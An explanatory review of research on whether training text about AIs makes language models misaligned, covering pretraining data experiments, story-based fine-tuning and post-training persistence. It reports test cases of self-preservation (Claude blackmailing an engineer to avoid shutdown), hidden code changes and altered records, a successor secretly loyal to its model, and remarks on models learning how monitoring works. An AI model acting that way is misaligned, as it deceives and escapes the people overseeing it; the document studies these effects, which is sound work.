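In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word of its training text. Given a prompt that begins "You are an AI assistant", it has to predict what such an assistant would do, and everything in its training text about AIs is relevant. Turner uses the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the worrying case in which writers predict that AIs will be misaligned, meaning they will pursue aims their developers don't want, and models trained on those predictions behave accordingly.

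Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a small demonstration of the mechanism. Researchers trained a model on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model in a prompt that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. The model had combined separate facts about a chatbot and applied them to itself, though its training included no examples of the chatbot speaking German.

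Turner told Transformer that the problem was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real. He had noticed that the misbehaviour researchers find in models often matches what people had already predicted online. The predictions may have been correct, researchers may look only for the kinds of misbehaviour they expect, or the models may have learned the misbehaviour from the predictions.

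*Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) reports that analyses of open models such as Meta's LLaMA found a "massive preponderance" of fiction in their training data. But most novels contain no AI, and the share of fiction in the data can't by itself show what a model learns from the few that do.

### Training models on good and bad AIs

In the most direct test, *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models from scratch on text that differed in what it said about AI. The models had 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and each was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a list of blocked terms to filter out writing about AI and about sinister machines such as HAL 9000, which removed roughly 9% of the text. Two more were trained on the ordinary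 text plus about 1% of invented documents about AIs facing a serious choice. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one of which was misaligned. They based one question on the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 prepares to build Agent-5. In it, the model has to design its own successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The researchers wrote no matching documents for about a third of the questions, to check whether any effect extended to situations the models had not read about.

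| What the model read | Misaligned answers, matching documents | Misaligned answers, no matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to situations that no document had covered. The bad documents raised misaligned answers by six points, to 51%, on the questions they matched and not at all on the others. Each question appeared with its answers in both orders, so a model that always chose the first answer would score exactly 50%. A score of 51% therefore doesn't show that a model prefers misaligned answers, and the ordinary model's 45% is also close to 50%.

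Tice and colleagues trained only one model on each mixture because each run was expensive. The models were also too weak to carry out any of the plans they chose between. Choosing between two written answers shows which one the model predicts an AI assistant would give, but not whether a more capable model would act on that prediction.

### Articles, stories and human characters

None of this evidence separates the effect of fiction from that of other writing about AI. The invented documents included science fiction passages and film summaries, but also research papers, news articles and textbook chapters. Blocking terms removed factual writing about AI as well as the novels.

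Tice and colleagues tested two kinds of stories on their own, and both did much worse than the targeted documents. They rewrote public-domain books to include a kind and steady AI, such as a cheerful artificial companion for Huckleberry Finn. They also tried more than 28,000 new stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. The researchers suggest that most of a story is about scenery and other characters, and that a small model may not be able to apply a lesson from a river journey to a decision about its own shutdown. The targeted documents were also much closer to the test questions.

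Anthropic had more success with stories, using larger models. In the company's earlier tests, which used invented scenarios, Claude sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, think Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it had learned to expect AIs to behave, "most likely" from science fiction. In a related sabotage test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits that explanation.

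Researchers trained models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. Together these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test, even though the stories weren't about blackmail and many described an AI staying calm in a difficult conversation.

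The results support the idea that good stories help, but they are weak evidence that bad ones caused the misconduct. The researchers added good stories without removing bad ones, so the result might have been the same if Claude had got its expectations from news reports or from human blackmailers. In a separate experiment, a small set of conversations in which Claude advised users on ethical dilemmas also reduced the misconduct, to about 1%. Anthropic has since reported other failures in simulated work, such as altering records and hiding a change to code.

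A model can learn harmful behavior from fictional characters who aren't machines. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people helping each other. In 100 of the stories, the helper responded to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model then gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. When the training set contained no such stories, the rate after an insult was 0.9%.

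The model also learned more from characters who resembled it. In another experiment, helpful characters talked about bees when told not to do something, and dismissive ones talked about crows, or the other way round. The model showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. If this holds for fiction in general, a courteous machine that goes wrong for good reasons, like Prime Intellect, could be a worse influence than the Terminator. But these stories were plotless and only 500 to 1,000 words long, and thousands of them came in a row at the end of the model's training. A novel is a tiny part of a model's training data and usually appears much earlier.

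### Does the effect survive later training?

After pretraining, developers train a model further to be helpful and safe, and this post-training could erase what the model learned from its pretraining text. Tice and colleagues gave all four of their models the same post-training, first on more than two million example conversations and then on which of two answers is better. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AIs gave misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one pretrained on ordinary text.

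The model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs also finished below 34%, which counts against the simple theory that such documents make a model behave badly. They may have given the model a clearer representation of misbehaviour, making the misbehaviour easier for post-training to remove. However, the documents did cause a lasting increase in misbehaviour when they came near the end of pretraining.

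Their post-training didn't include reinforcement learning, which developers now use on a large scale to train the most capable models. Kutasov and colleagues did test the effect of reinforcement learning, and the benefit of the constitution documents lasted. But their exercises rewarded harmless behaviour, so the later training encouraged the same behaviour as the documents. They don't claim that their methods would protect a model whose exercises reward cheating.

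A model can keep bad behaviour that further training seems to have removed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it misbehave in unrelated conversations. Training it on ten thousand examples of good behaviour then reduced the misaligned answers to about 0.1%, but when a prompt mentioned coding, substantial misbehaviour returned on two of the eight test questions. The training data was code, not fiction, but a model that learned bad behaviour from stories might likewise show it only when its situation resembled a plot.

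The documents a model is trained on early can also change what it learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different documents about their intended values, then fine-tuned them identically, and the models ended up with different values. If that is typical, stories may help determine what a model learns from later training, so it is too simple to ask only whether that training erases their effect.

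### The cost of removing the stories

Developers could filter out stories about dangerous AI. In the *Alignment Pretraining* experiment, filtering reduced the average score on seven tests of general ability by only about one percentage point, while adding the good documents reduced it by two to four. Each model was trained only once, so some of that difference could be chance. Filtering was much less effective than adding the good documents at reducing misaligned answers. Doing both reduced the share of misaligned answers before post-training to about 4%.

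Removing all fiction from the training data would probably do far more harm than removing only stories about AI villains. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) argues that novels are valuable training material because they follow many characters who each know only part of the situation, and whose mistaken beliefs change over hundreds of pages. The essay offers this as a hunch about why developers want books so much and does not measure the gain. A filter aimed only at AI villains would leave most of that material in.

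A filter also has to catch roughly 90% of the harmful examples, according to Transformer. It would remove safety research along with the novels. Losing that research might be useful where it describes how developers monitor their models, since a misaligned model would then have to work out the methods for itself, but it would be a loss if developers wanted the model to help with safety research. Developers could instead keep the stories and label them as bad examples, so that a model could learn to recognise similar, unlabelled ones.

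A science fiction writer who commented on the Transformer article thought all of this was irrelevant, because fictional AIs seize power as a result of instrumental convergence and real ones would do the same. The experiments don't rule this out. They show that what a small model reads affects which answer it gives, but a model that plans well enough could work out from any text about getting things done that staying switched on is useful. Filtering would then help less as models became more capable, and the example of an AI that sees this advantage and declines it might help more.
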